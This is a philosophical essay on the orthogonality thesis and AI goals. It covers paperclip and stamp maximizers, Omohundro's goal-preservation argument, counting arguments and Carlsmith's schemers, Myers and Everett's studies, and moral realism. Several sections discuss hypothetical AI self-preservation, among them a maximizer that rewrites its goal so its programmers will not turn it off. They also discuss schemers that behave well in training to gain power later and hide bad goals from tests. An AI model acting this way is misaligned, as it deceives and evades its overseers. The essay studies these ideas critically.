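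Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in the strong form. In comments on the article, he suggested that powerful systems might work best when they pursue rewards from their own sensors, and that aiming them at anything in the outside world might always make them somewhat less efficient. Complicated goals might also take more resources to pursue than simple ones, because a system has to keep consulting them. If so, human values would probably be at a disadvantage, and a simple goal such as making paperclips might do rather well.

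Christiano thought a small disadvantage would be regrettable but not catastrophic. He imagined two projects racing to build the most powerful system, whose productivity each varied randomly, typically by a factor of two. With a 5% handicap, the slower project would still have about a 48% chance of winning. So the strong form could be false with little practical effect, and its being false would not imply that intelligent machines tend to be good.

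### Armstrong's construction

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, tried to show directly that intelligent agents with strange goals could exist. He set moral realism aside because philosophers could not settle the dispute over it by observation, and he wanted to know what goals people could put into a machine.

He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to obtain as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong uses it as an imaginary designer:

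1. For any goal whose achievement we can measure, we can define a reward that an agent gets by achieving it.
2. An agent like AIXI, with unlimited computing power, would pursue that reward extremely well.
3. Suppose it could affect our world only by designing a machine small enough to exist here. It would design the machine that best achieved the goal.
4. So a highly effective machine with that goal could exist in our world.

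The last step is the doubtful one, because if a strange goal itself made machines less intelligent, even the best possible machine for that goal might not be very good at achieving it. Armstrong replies by listing what anyone who thinks so would have to accept. For example, a human society that was strongly motivated to build an efficient machine with the goal would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources, and any attempt to train or evolve one would have to fail too.

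Armstrong adds that the society would also have to be unable to pursue the goal itself, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. This goes too far, because people who make paperclips for money have other final goals, such as feeding their children, and a critic could say that their intelligence depends on these. Armstrong answers this objection elsewhere in the paper. A person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything and stays just as clever. Engineers could likewise build a machine from a clever subsystem whose goal is to survive and a simple one that threatens to destroy it unless it pursues some other goal. The machine as a whole would then pursue that other goal. A philosopher might say that its real final goal was survival, but if the threat required paperclips, it would still make them.

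His best argument concerns Oracles, which are superintelligent systems that only answer questions accurately. Suppose somebody connects an Oracle to a machine of ordinary human intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they are a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. In the factory example, the Oracle would fill in the predictions and the ordinary machine would only have to find the largest number in one column. So anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could pursue paperclips must also think that nobody could build an Oracle, or that every Oracle would refuse to answer such a machine. It is hard to see why skill at answering questions would make an Oracle impossible to build or cause it to refuse.

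*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong spends most of his effort arguing against an unnecessarily strong claim, "convergence", the claim that all superintelligences designed by people would have one of a few goals. The orthogonality thesis would also be false if there were large classes of goals that none of these superintelligences could have, which Armstrong calls "incompleteness". He admits that his arguments work less well against incompleteness. But the Oracle argument, if it works at all, works for any goal that an ordinary machine could have, including making paperclips.

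### Why a maximizer would keep its goal

Even if engineers could build a paperclip maximizer, it might give up paperclips as it became more intelligent. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard reply in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas by which they score outcomes, from being changed.

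Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. If he were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he could foresee that it would lead to murders. Similarly, suppose a maximizer expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a million if it adopts the goal of looking after people. It has to compare these futures by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and notes that it applies only to final goals.

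Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she gives up the goal after the first. She does no painting on the second day, but she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she isn't failing to take the means to any goal she has. A critic in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online debate about the paper, replies that she was irrational at the moment she decided to give up the goal, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be if she gave up the goal.

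The debate also brings out that two kinds of agent would behave differently. Let s<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time t, V<sub>0</sub> the agent's present way of scoring states, and V<sub>t</sub> whatever way it will have at time t. An agent might choose so as to maximize either of these:

- E[Σ<sub>t</sub> V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)], the expected total of future scores by its *present* goal
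- E[Σ<sub>t</sub> V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)], the expected total by whatever goals it will have *then*

An agent that uses its present goal to judge a possible change of goal will normally protect that goal, like Gandhi. An agent that judges the change by the goal it would have afterward would gladly adopt one that was very easy to satisfy. The two agents could be equally intelligent.

The argument from goal stability works for the paperclip maximizer because we have described it as scoring the future by how many paperclips it contains. The argument doesn't show that every intelligent machine would keep its goal. Southan and his co-authors are right that a machine that is good at choosing means to its goal won't necessarily keep that goal, but their argument gives no reason to expect that a machine that abandoned paperclips would choose something better.

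### When a maximizer has reason to change

An agent that judges possible futures by its current goal may still sometimes do best by changing that goal. Bostrom lists four kinds of case. The agent may want other people to trust it, or those people may have preferences about its goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or storing part of its goal may take up more memory than that part is worth.

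Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate the case of trust with a story about a paperclip maximizer. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise as soon as it was safe from being turned off. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and what its programmers want.

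Some invented numbers show why this could make sense. Suppose the machine would make 1,000 million paperclips if it kept its original goal and stayed on, but only 5 million if the programmers turned it off, which it thinks 90% likely. By keeping its goal, it can expect

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5 = 104.5 million paperclips.

If it changes its goal, they will leave it on, and it will both serve them and make 400 million paperclips, so by its original standard it should change.

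The change helps the machine only if the programmers can see at least part of it, so the machine in the story makes its code easier to understand. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

Miller and colleagues call this a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, because whether the machine changes its goal depends on how intelligent it is. They say it refutes only the version on which, in any given environment, nearly every goal is compatible with nearly every level of intelligence. For nearly every such pair, there could still be *some* environment in which the two are compatible. They accept that a machine far more powerful than everyone else would not need to bargain and could keep its original goal. The example doesn't refute Armstrong's version either, because he claims only that agents with such goals can exist, not that they would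 keep them in every situation.

The example gives little reason to hope that intelligence makes machines good. The maximizer comes to care about people because that is the best way to get more paperclips, not because it discovers that paperclips are worthless, and a different bargain could have given it different goals. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximizer allies itself with a machine that wants thumbtacks, and each adopts both goals. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. To avoid a war, they agree to share its preferences, because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of all the paperclips. The former paperclip maximizer ends up wanting paperclips not to exist. Miller and his co-authors think that, where competition is fierce enough, nearly all surviving machines might come to have almost the same goal, but it would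 be whatever goal best helped them survive.

### Which version of the distinction each author needs

The motivational version of the fact-value distinction gives Bostrom's argument some support, but he doesn't need it if any of his three alternatives works. He never uses the logical version. Yudkowsky starts from the logical version but needs only the much weaker premise that we can discover many facts without deciding what is better. Armstrong needs none of the four versions, because he argues from how designers could combine predictions with goals.

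Closing the logical gap need not affect the maximizer. It could follow a proof that the safety guards ought to stay and still remove them, just as Jones could follow Searle's derivation and keep the five dollars. The same is true of the conceptual version of the gap. If "better" meant "with fewer deaths", the machine could work out from the column of deaths which policy was better, but it would still choose the policy with the most paperclips.

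But all three authors have to reject the view that no agent can do what it understands to be wrong. If that view were true, and no agent could plan brilliantly without understanding right and wrong, there could be no brilliant paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the thesis contradicts the view that knowledge of what is right must motivate every being that has it. Rejecting that view doesn't require the full Humean theory, because moral beliefs might motivate some agents without motivating all of them.

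None of the three depends on the metaphysical version of the fact-value distinction, that there are no value facts. Showing that making paperclips is as well justified as curing diseases would require that version, or at least something like Street's view that all reasons depend on what an agent already values. The possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximizer is not evidence for either view.

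## The stamp collector: from "any goal is possible" to "AI goals are arbitrary"

The most popular version of the argument comes from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He had described an imaginary machine with an internet connection and one final goal, to collect stamps. It calculates how many stamps each possible sequence of messages would bring in, sends the best sequence, and eventually turns the whole world into stamps. Many viewers objected. Some said such a single-minded machine would be stupid. Others said a superintelligence would be better than people at moral reasoning, so if it decided to kill everyone, that must be the right thing to do. Miles answered them in a video called "Intelligence and Stupidity", which relies on the is-ought gap much more heavily than Bostrom or Yudkowsky do.

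### Snow and coats

Miles starts with an ordinary remark: it's snowing, so you ought to put on a coat. If you ask why, someone might tell you that snow means it's cold, that people without coats get cold, and that people who get too cold freeze to death. However many facts of this kind he adds, it won't follow that you ought to put on a coat unless he also assumes something like "you ought to stay alive". Miles then applies this to machines. His argument seems to run as follows, with a star beside the premises that he needs but hardly argues for:

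1. No "ought" statement follows from "is" statements alone.
2. Intelligence is skill at answering "is" questions, such as what would happen if I did this.\*
3. Having a final goal is like accepting an "ought" statement.\*
4. Intelligence could give an agent a final goal, or take one away, only by deriving an "ought" from an "is".\*
5. So intelligence can't give an agent a final goal or take one away.
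6. So any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

Restricting intelligence to "is" questions is a harmless choice of definition, much like Bostrom's. It is less clear that having a goal is like accepting an "ought". A smoker may want a cigarette yet think he ought not to have one. If a goal isn't a statement, we can't directly infer from the is-ought gap where goals can come from.

Miles never states the fourth premise, and it seems false of people. A hunter who tracks elephants for their ivory might learn over the years to tell them apart, watch them linger over the bones of their dead, and one day find that he no longer wants to shoot them and would like them left in peace. What he learned changed what he wanted, but not by inference, so he hasn't derived an "ought" from an "is". A Humean would say that it changed what he wanted only because he already had some capacity for sympathy.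 That may be right, but his final goals have still changed.

Could the same thing happen to the stamp collector? Miles asks how good a machine would have to be at predicting how many stamps its actions will produce before it stopped caring about stamps and started feeding the hungry. The question is effective because he has described a machine that always takes the action leading to the most stamps and has no sympathy that new facts could awaken. That description supports his conclusion, and the is-ought gap adds very little.

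He is right to conclude that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wanted and want only stamps, so intelligence alone doesn't rule that goal out. This is enough to answer the viewers who thought a superintelligent stamp collector was a contradiction in terms.

### Can a final goal be stupid?

Miles also says that final goals can't be stupid, because there is nothing to judge them against. Like Hume, he allows that people can be wrong about the facts or choose means that don't serve their goals. Going out in the snow without a coat is stupid for most people but sensible for someone who has just left a sauna and wants to cool down. He suggests that collecting stamps seems stupid to us because it would be a terrible way to achieve what people want. The things people care about would seem just as stupid to the stamp collector, because they lead to so few stamps.

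If a goal is stupid only when it serves some further goal badly, then by definition no final goal is stupid. But there may be other standards for judging final goals. Parfit, for example, would ask whether the goal's object is worth wanting. Miles doesn't seem to believe that all goals are equally good either. In the same video he says that moral behaviour depends on having the *right* final goals, and that if we built a superintelligence and it decided to kill us, we would have made a mistake.

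### From possible to probable

Near the end of the video, Miles states his conclusion in two ways. He says that it is possible to create a powerful intelligence that will pursue any goal we can specify. He also says that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, which is a far stronger claim. Muggsy Bogues, who was 1.60 metres tall, played fourteen seasons in the NBA, so a short man can be a professional basketball player. But a man's chance of being one still depends heavily on his height.

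The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people who worry about AI often slide between claims like these. It distinguishes three readings of the orthogonality thesis:

- **Possibility:** almost any final goal could in principle go with high intelligence, so an AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- **Substantial risk:** there is a real chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise.
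- **Independence:** intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so a friendly AI is extremely unlikely.

According to the essay, Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the claim about possibility, but people talk as if the arguments established one of the other claims. When challenged, they retreat to the claim about possibility, which is easy to defend.

The essay's author ran two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Somebody then pointed out that these respondents might have meant only that neither strictly implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, but an early commenter had already said that independence was clearly false. The polls are too small and too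 muddled to show how common the mistake is. The author guesses that anywhere from 20% to 80% of members of the effective altruism movement who know the thesis make it.

The name "orthogonality" probably encourages the mistake, since statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph may too. But a graph of people's heights and weights also has axes at right angles, and tall people still tend to be heavier. Even careful writers use language that allows both readings. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* introduces the thesis as roughly the claim that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, but then explains that intelligence doesn't *guarantee* any particular goal, which is only the claim about possibility.

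The essay also quotes a stronger claim from Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compares spending on AI safety with spending on foods that people could produce without sunlight after a nuclear war. They write that the goals of a self-improving AI "are essentially arbitrary", and cite only Bostrom's 2012 paper for this. If "arbitrary" means unpredictable, Bostrom's paper doesn't support the claim. He argues that nearly any goal is possible, but he expects some goals more than others because he thinks a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build into a machine.

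The sentence does little to weaken the argument of Denkenberger and colleagues, who conclude only that there is "a potentially serious risk". That conclusion requires only that nobody can rule out dangerous goals. Showing that dangerous goals are *likely* takes another argument. Miles offers one in a comment that the forum essay quotes, where he asks why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals unless we have a specific reason to.

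### Counting goals

This is usually called the counting argument. Of the vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction would be safe for people. So unless we have good reason to expect a machine to end up with a safe goal, it will probably end up with an unsafe one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes the difficulty as "hitting a narrow target" and applies the argument to "schemers", machines that behave well during training because they hope to gain power later. A schemer could do well in training with almost any long-term goal, whereas other machines would need fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers.

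Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and 10 of them are benign. If building a machine were like drawing a goal out of a hat, the chance of a benign one would be 1%. Now suppose that training makes each benign goal 500 times as likely as each of the others. It is as if each benign goal had 500 tickets in the hat and each of the other 990 had one. The chance of a benign goal is then

(10 × 500) / (10 × 500 + 990) = 5,000 / 5,990 ≈ 83%.

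Benign goals are just as rare as before, but with these numbers, if training favours each benign goal by 99 to 1, the chance of getting one is exactly 50%. So we can infer very little from the rarity of benign goals until we also know how strongly training favours them.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 sums involving numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such sums, and almost all the ways of getting those 992 right get most of the rest wrong. If we went by counting, we would expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on everything else, but such networks learn to add. Networks that fail on new examples can exist, since other researchers have deliberately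 trained some that get nearly all their training examples right and do no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training doesn't lead to them.

Counting also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We could count collecting stamps as one goal, or count collecting French stamps and collecting Peruvian stamps as two. We could divide the goal of helping people just as finely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this with a puzzle of Joseph Bertrand's. Suppose we draw a line at random across a circle, from edge to edge. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? The answer is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question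 has no answer until we specify how the line is chosen. Similarly, we can't say how likely a "random" goal is to be benign without saying what process produces it.

The stamp collector may make picking an AI's goal at random seem more natural than it is. We imagine a general-purpose planner with a slot for a goal, where somebody has put "stamps" but could have put anything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce machines like this. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of knowledge that was useless for its actual task, and engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for one task than by assembling it from reusable parts. If a machine learns its skills and its goals together, there may never be a point at which it has the skills but could still acquire any goal.

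These objections defeat the step from "most goals are bad" to "a bad goal is likely", but they don't show that a bad goal is unlikely, because a bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence against it. Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. They need their other claims, about what networks learn easily, to support so low a figure.

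### The defenders' reply

In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, some defenders of the counting argument agree that we shouldn't treat all goals as equally likely. They suggest giving more weight to simple goals, since training may find them more easily. But they think benign goals would still be rare on any reasonable weighting, because what people want is complicated. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, another defender says that to make friendly goals likely, we would have to put a lot of very specific information into the process that produces them.

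But developers do try to put in such information. That essay compares goals with legs. Of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet mice and most other animals as clever as mice have legs, because evolution favoured legs. The essay adds that nobody really knows how hard it would be to set up a process that favoured sparing people as strongly as evolution favoured legs. The defender grants that nearly all the work lies in finding out how the details of training change the odds. By this point the two sides agree about what the counting argument can show and disagree mainly about training.

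A stronger reply is that training can't tell some bad goals from good ones. *If Anyone Builds It* has the example of an AI that people train to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, but it might instead come to like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, or approving looks from its owner. All of these would lead it to paint the barn. Suppose that in the earlier example training favours 20 such near misses just as strongly as the 10 benign goals, leaving 970 that it doesn't favour. The chance of a benign goal then falls from 83% to

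5,000 / (5,000 + 10,000 + 970) ≈ 31%.

This is a better argument than counting all possible goals, because it gives a reason why training might not give an AI the goals we intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions a similar reason, that we can't state our values precisely and so often reward a machine for something that only roughly matches them.

Defenders also have an answer to the example of the network that learned to add. Testing a network on new sums reveals whether it has merely memorized the old ones. But a machine clever enough to know what its developers wanted could give the right answers in both training and tests whatever its goal was, so good performance would be poor evidence of a good goal. This reply assumes that the machine acquires a bad goal and the ability to hide it before training has given it a better one. Whether that is likely depends on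 how training works and can't be determined from the number of possible goals.

So the defenders are right that anyone who says AI will be safe should have a positive reason to expect benign goals. But the lack of such a reason doesn't justify the 1% figure. That figure assumes that every goal on a certain list is equally likely, which is itself a claim about how machines get their goals. It would also be odd to use this argument to call goals unpredictable, because anyone who accepts it is predicting with 99% confidence that the goal won't be benign.

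### Do people expect cleverer machines to be kinder?

The viewers who wrote to Miles assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral, which is the opposite mistake from thinking that a machine's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants, most of them British, to test how common the viewers' assumption is.

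In one of the main studies, 695 people read about an agent that was either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found the agent extremely intelligent, and others that experts had found its intelligence very low. Participants rated the more intelligent agent as more moral, whether it was the man or the AI. In another study, with 739 people, the agent started with low intelligence or low morality and then improved dramatically, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. When the agent's intelligence improved, people's ratings of its morality also rose, more so for OmegaAI than for Tom.

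These participants might have meant only that a more intelligent agent would know more about right and wrong, which is reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore ran two more studies, with 353 and 362 people, that separated moral competence from moral motivation. To measure competence, they asked, for example, how well the agent understood moral norms and could predict harm. To measure motivation, they asked how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

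Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to be better motivated, though the effect on competence was larger. In the study where the agent's intelligence suddenly increased, the effect on motivation was large for OmegaAI (1.07 standard deviations) and about half as large for Tom (0.56).

A final study asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change the agent, on a scale from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". On average, they expected it to increase the agent's moral competence and moral motivation. They also expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, since a surgeon is more trustworthy with a knife than most people and also more capable of killing someone with it. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes made the AI seem more dangerous, sometimes less, and sometimes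 made no difference.

The studies are limited because people rated an imaginary machine from a short description, and they might behave differently towards a real one. But the main result appeared with several designs and two definitions of intelligence, so it probably isn't due to the wording. It also doesn't look like a simple halo effect, in which one good quality makes everything about a person seem better, because the effects differed between Tom and the AI and between competence and motivation.

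The participants were not necessarily wrong. Myers and Everett use the is-ought gap, much as Miles does, to argue that an AI's intelligence should give us "no diagnostic information" about its goals. But they also say, correctly, that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and morality in practice, and they cite evidence that more capable AI systems now tend to agree better with human moral judgments. If there is such a correlation, intelligence does give us some information about an AI's goals. Myers and Everett attribute the correlation to developers' safety work and warn that it could disappear if developers put in less effort.

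Someone who hears that a company's new model is smarter than the last, and guesses that it is also better behaved, may therefore be reasoning sensibly about how companies train their models. Participants' answers in the final study are harder to defend. The description mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence, yet they expected the machine to care more about people as a result.

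## A superintelligence that knows the moral truth

Someone who expects a more intelligent machine to care more about people could argue that if a machine reasoned better than any moral philosopher, it would discover that people matter and paperclips don't, and would then lose interest in paperclips. Miles would answer that intelligence is only skill at getting what you want. But a machine with enough of that skill would learn a great deal about the world, and if there are moral truths to learn, learning them might change what it wanted.

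Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that three things would have to be true for this to happen:

1. **Existence:** there are objective moral truths.
2. **Knowledge:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. **Motivation:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it is true. He labels the last premise "internalism", but it is stronger than the usual view of that name, which allows other desires to outweigh moral motivation. The argument needs the stronger premise because the machine must actually stop making paperclips.

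We can't dismiss the argument just by pointing to how we have described the machine. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and adopt it. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine can have a fixed goal of making paperclips whatever it learns, which the three premises together rule out.

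### What metaethicists believe

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions, including some that correspond roughly to the premises about existence and motivation. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives the figures for specialists in metaethics. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism. The survey did not ask whether anyone can know moral truths, but Dung says that scepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

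About 27% of metaethicists (0.65 × 0.41) would accept both realism and internalism if realists were just as likely as other metaethicists to be internalists. If the same people answered both questions, the two shares are compatible with any overlap between about 7% (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) and 41%. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably below 27%. Realists' tendency towards externalism isn't surprising, since giving up internalism is one of the simplest ways for a realist to keep the Humean theory of motivation.

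Someone who accepts both views may still not accept what Häggström's argument needs. Many internalists think only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. "Realism" is also ambiguous. The online comment *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* argues that the philosophers who took the survey interpreted the question in different ways.

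Philosophers in general are as divided about motivation as the specialists. In the survey, 41% of 1,429 respondents favored internalism, 39% favored externalism and 12% were undecided. When people who didn't know the issue well enough to answer are also counted, support for internalism fell from 35% in the 2009 survey to 30%, and support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%. This division shows that the premise about motivation is far from a safe assumption, though the percentages are not probabilities that a view is true.

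### Could a mind that grasps mathematics grasp morality?

Some realists think a superintelligence would easily learn the moral truth. They argue that a machine would need to know a lot of mathematics to take over the world. Nobody can see or touch the fact that there is no largest prime number, yet people discovered it by thinking. A machine that could learn such facts could use the same kind of reasoning to learn that suffering is bad. These realists think it would be as strange for a machine to reason brilliantly about everything else and miss this as for a great biologist not to believe in evolution.

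But a person who gets mathematics wrong can usually be led into a contradiction. Suppose he believes that some number p is the largest prime. If we multiply all the primes up to p and add 1, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1. Its prime factors must therefore all be larger than p, so his belief was false. Nobody has found a similar proof against the ideally coherent Caligula. Michael Smith's two imaginary philosophers also removed every inconsistency from their views and still disagreed. If moral reasoning only makes our beliefs more coherent, a machine that starts with the wrong moral beliefs may never reach the truth, however well it reasons. The realist therefore has to say that reasoning also lets a mind see that some starting points are correct.

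Carlsmith has a thought experiment that makes this hard to believe. A robot called Rosie wants to follow the instructions in a sealed envelope that nobody has ever opened. Her maker gave her strong intuitions about what the instructions are, but he chose those intuitions by asking Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel said helium, so Rosie feels sure that she ought to produce as much helium as possible. When she finds out where this feeling came from, she should conclude that she has no idea what is in the envelope. Thinking harder, even with a million times more intelligence, would make her opinions about helium more consistent but no more likely to be right.

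Carlsmith thinks one popular kind of realism puts everybody in Rosie's position. On this view, moral facts are not part of the natural world and do not cause anything that happens in it, so they had no influence on the evolution and upbringing that gave us our moral intuitions. If goodness somehow moved from happiness to eating bricks, we would still praise happiness. A superintelligence would have no more access to the moral facts than we do.

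David Enoch, a realist and a critic of Korsgaard's approach, suggests in reply that survival is at least somewhat good and that evolution gave us values that help us survive, so our values are roughly right even though moral facts did not cause them. Carlsmith objects that Rosie might as well say that, luckily, the envelope does contain instructions to make helium. Enoch's answer also doesn't support the argument about superintelligence. It explains why evolved creatures might start with roughly the right values, but a machine that started out valuing paperclips would not have had this luck.

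Realists can reply that numbers don't cause anything either, yet we clearly know about them. Carlsmith thinks the comparison has some force, but he also thinks mathematicians believe there is no largest prime at least partly *because* there isn't one. If moral facts explain moral beliefs in a similar way, we should expect intelligent aliens to come to agree with us about right and wrong, as we expect them to agree about primes. We should also expect a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to see that happiness is better than paperclips. Carlsmith doubts that it would. He has shown that realists who claim this kind of moral knowledge are making a risky prediction about what minds will come to believe, though his doubt isn't evidence against that prediction.

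Cornell realists such as Boyd can avoid the problem, because they think moral facts are natural facts about what meets human needs. A machine could learn these facts the way it learns medicine or economics. But if moral facts are so ordinary, it is harder to see why learning them should change anyone's goals.

### "Yes, but so what?"

Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to win at the board game Go. It has worked out that it would win more often if everybody were dead. Suppose we tell it that killing everybody would break one of the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine can check that both claims are true. Häggström expects it to answer, in effect, "Yes, but so what", and carry on with its plan.

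Dung similarly separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write better papers on ethics than anyone alive, but if it only wanted to make paperclips, those papers would give it no motive to stop.

People seem to be a counterexample, since they sometimes reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung replies that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't convincing, because a man who comes to love a stepson he used to resent has acquired a new final goal that is nothing like the drive to breathe. Dung is more convincing when he adds that machines may get their goals differently from people.

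This reply assumes that something can motivate a machine only by serving a goal the machine already has. Anyone who believes in self-motivating moral truths will deny that. Dung therefore has a separate reply for strong internalists, who think moral truths motivate even irrational agents.

Strong internalists accept that there could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice but feels no motivation to do what is right. They say only that she isn't making genuine moral judgments, and their reason has nothing to do with how intelligent she is. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

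A defender of self-motivating moral truths would answer that this makes internalism sound like a rule about the word "judgment". She could claim, as Plato did, that fully understanding the good changes whoever understands it. On this view, neither the professor nor the machine fully understands the good. But a superintelligence, by definition, understands things better than we do, so it would understand what ordinary decent people can.

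This answer is coherent, but it makes the premise about knowledge much harder to defend. If moral knowledge is just the ability to say correctly which acts are wrong, a superintelligence would probably have it but might not care. If moral knowledge also includes being moved by it, anyone who has it cares, but we need a reason to think that a superintelligence would have it. Planning requires only the first kind of knowledge. The defender can refuse to call a machine superintelligent unless it has the second kind too, but then the machine that takes over the world may not be a superintelligence in her sense. An earlier statement of the objection, in *Superintelligence 9*, assumes that an agent has more true beliefs the more intelligent it is. That may be so, but the extra beliefs could all be about nonmoral subjects, such as steel.

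She might argue that a dangerous machine would need the richer kind. To defeat people, it would have to predict what they will do. People's behaviour partly depends on moral truths, because they see that some things are wrong and fight to prevent them. So the machine would have to understand those truths itself, and once it did, it would be moved by them as we are.

The argument is again weakest where it moves from predicting people to sharing their outlook. A historian can predict how a seventeenth-century court would treat a woman accused of witchcraft without believing in witches. The machine could likewise use our moral beliefs to predict what we do without holding those beliefs itself, even if they were true.

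Even an AI that would eventually discover the moral truth might do a great deal of harm first. Dung points out that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it surpassed people in a few strategically important fields.

### Müller and Cannon's Go player

The Go machine comes from Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, where it supports their argument that the usual case for existential risk relies on two senses of "intelligence". They accept that a superintelligence would escape human control if the word means general intelligence, and they accept the orthogonality thesis if it means instrumental intelligence. But the conclusion doesn't follow from premises that use the word in different senses, just as we can't infer from "Banks hold money" and "The river has banks" that the river has money.

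Müller and Cannon don't think the argument works with a single sense of intelligence either. A purely instrumental chess program, however good, is harmless as long as it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it has to think about things outside the game, such as its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses. They regard this ability to step back and consider the wider picture as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child uses it when he realises that the point is for both of them to have fun, and lets the child win. If the Go machine can step back far enough to think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, they say, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

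Häggström answers that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can. But intelligence also means rejecting falsehoods, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström suggests that for the Go machine, "negative utility" just means winning fewer games. If killing everybody made no difference to the number of games won, the machine would therefore reject the claim that doing so has negative utility.

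This reply is only half right. A machine that understood English would know that when Müller and Cannon say killing everybody would be bad, they don't mean that it would make anyone lose a game of Go. The machine doesn't need a private meaning for "bad", because it can agree that killing everybody would be bad in the ordinary sense and still ask why that should affect its plan, as it did with the Ten Commandments.

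A better answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary is that the machine thinks about bribes and power cuts because doing so helps it win. Asking whether winning matters doesn't normally help it win, so a machine that thinks only to win has little reason to pursue the question and no reason to act on the answer. Müller and Cannon's other illustration fits this explanation. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, and general intelligence to the general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle. But she does so to win the war. The adult who lets the child win is different only because he already cares whether the child enjoys the game.

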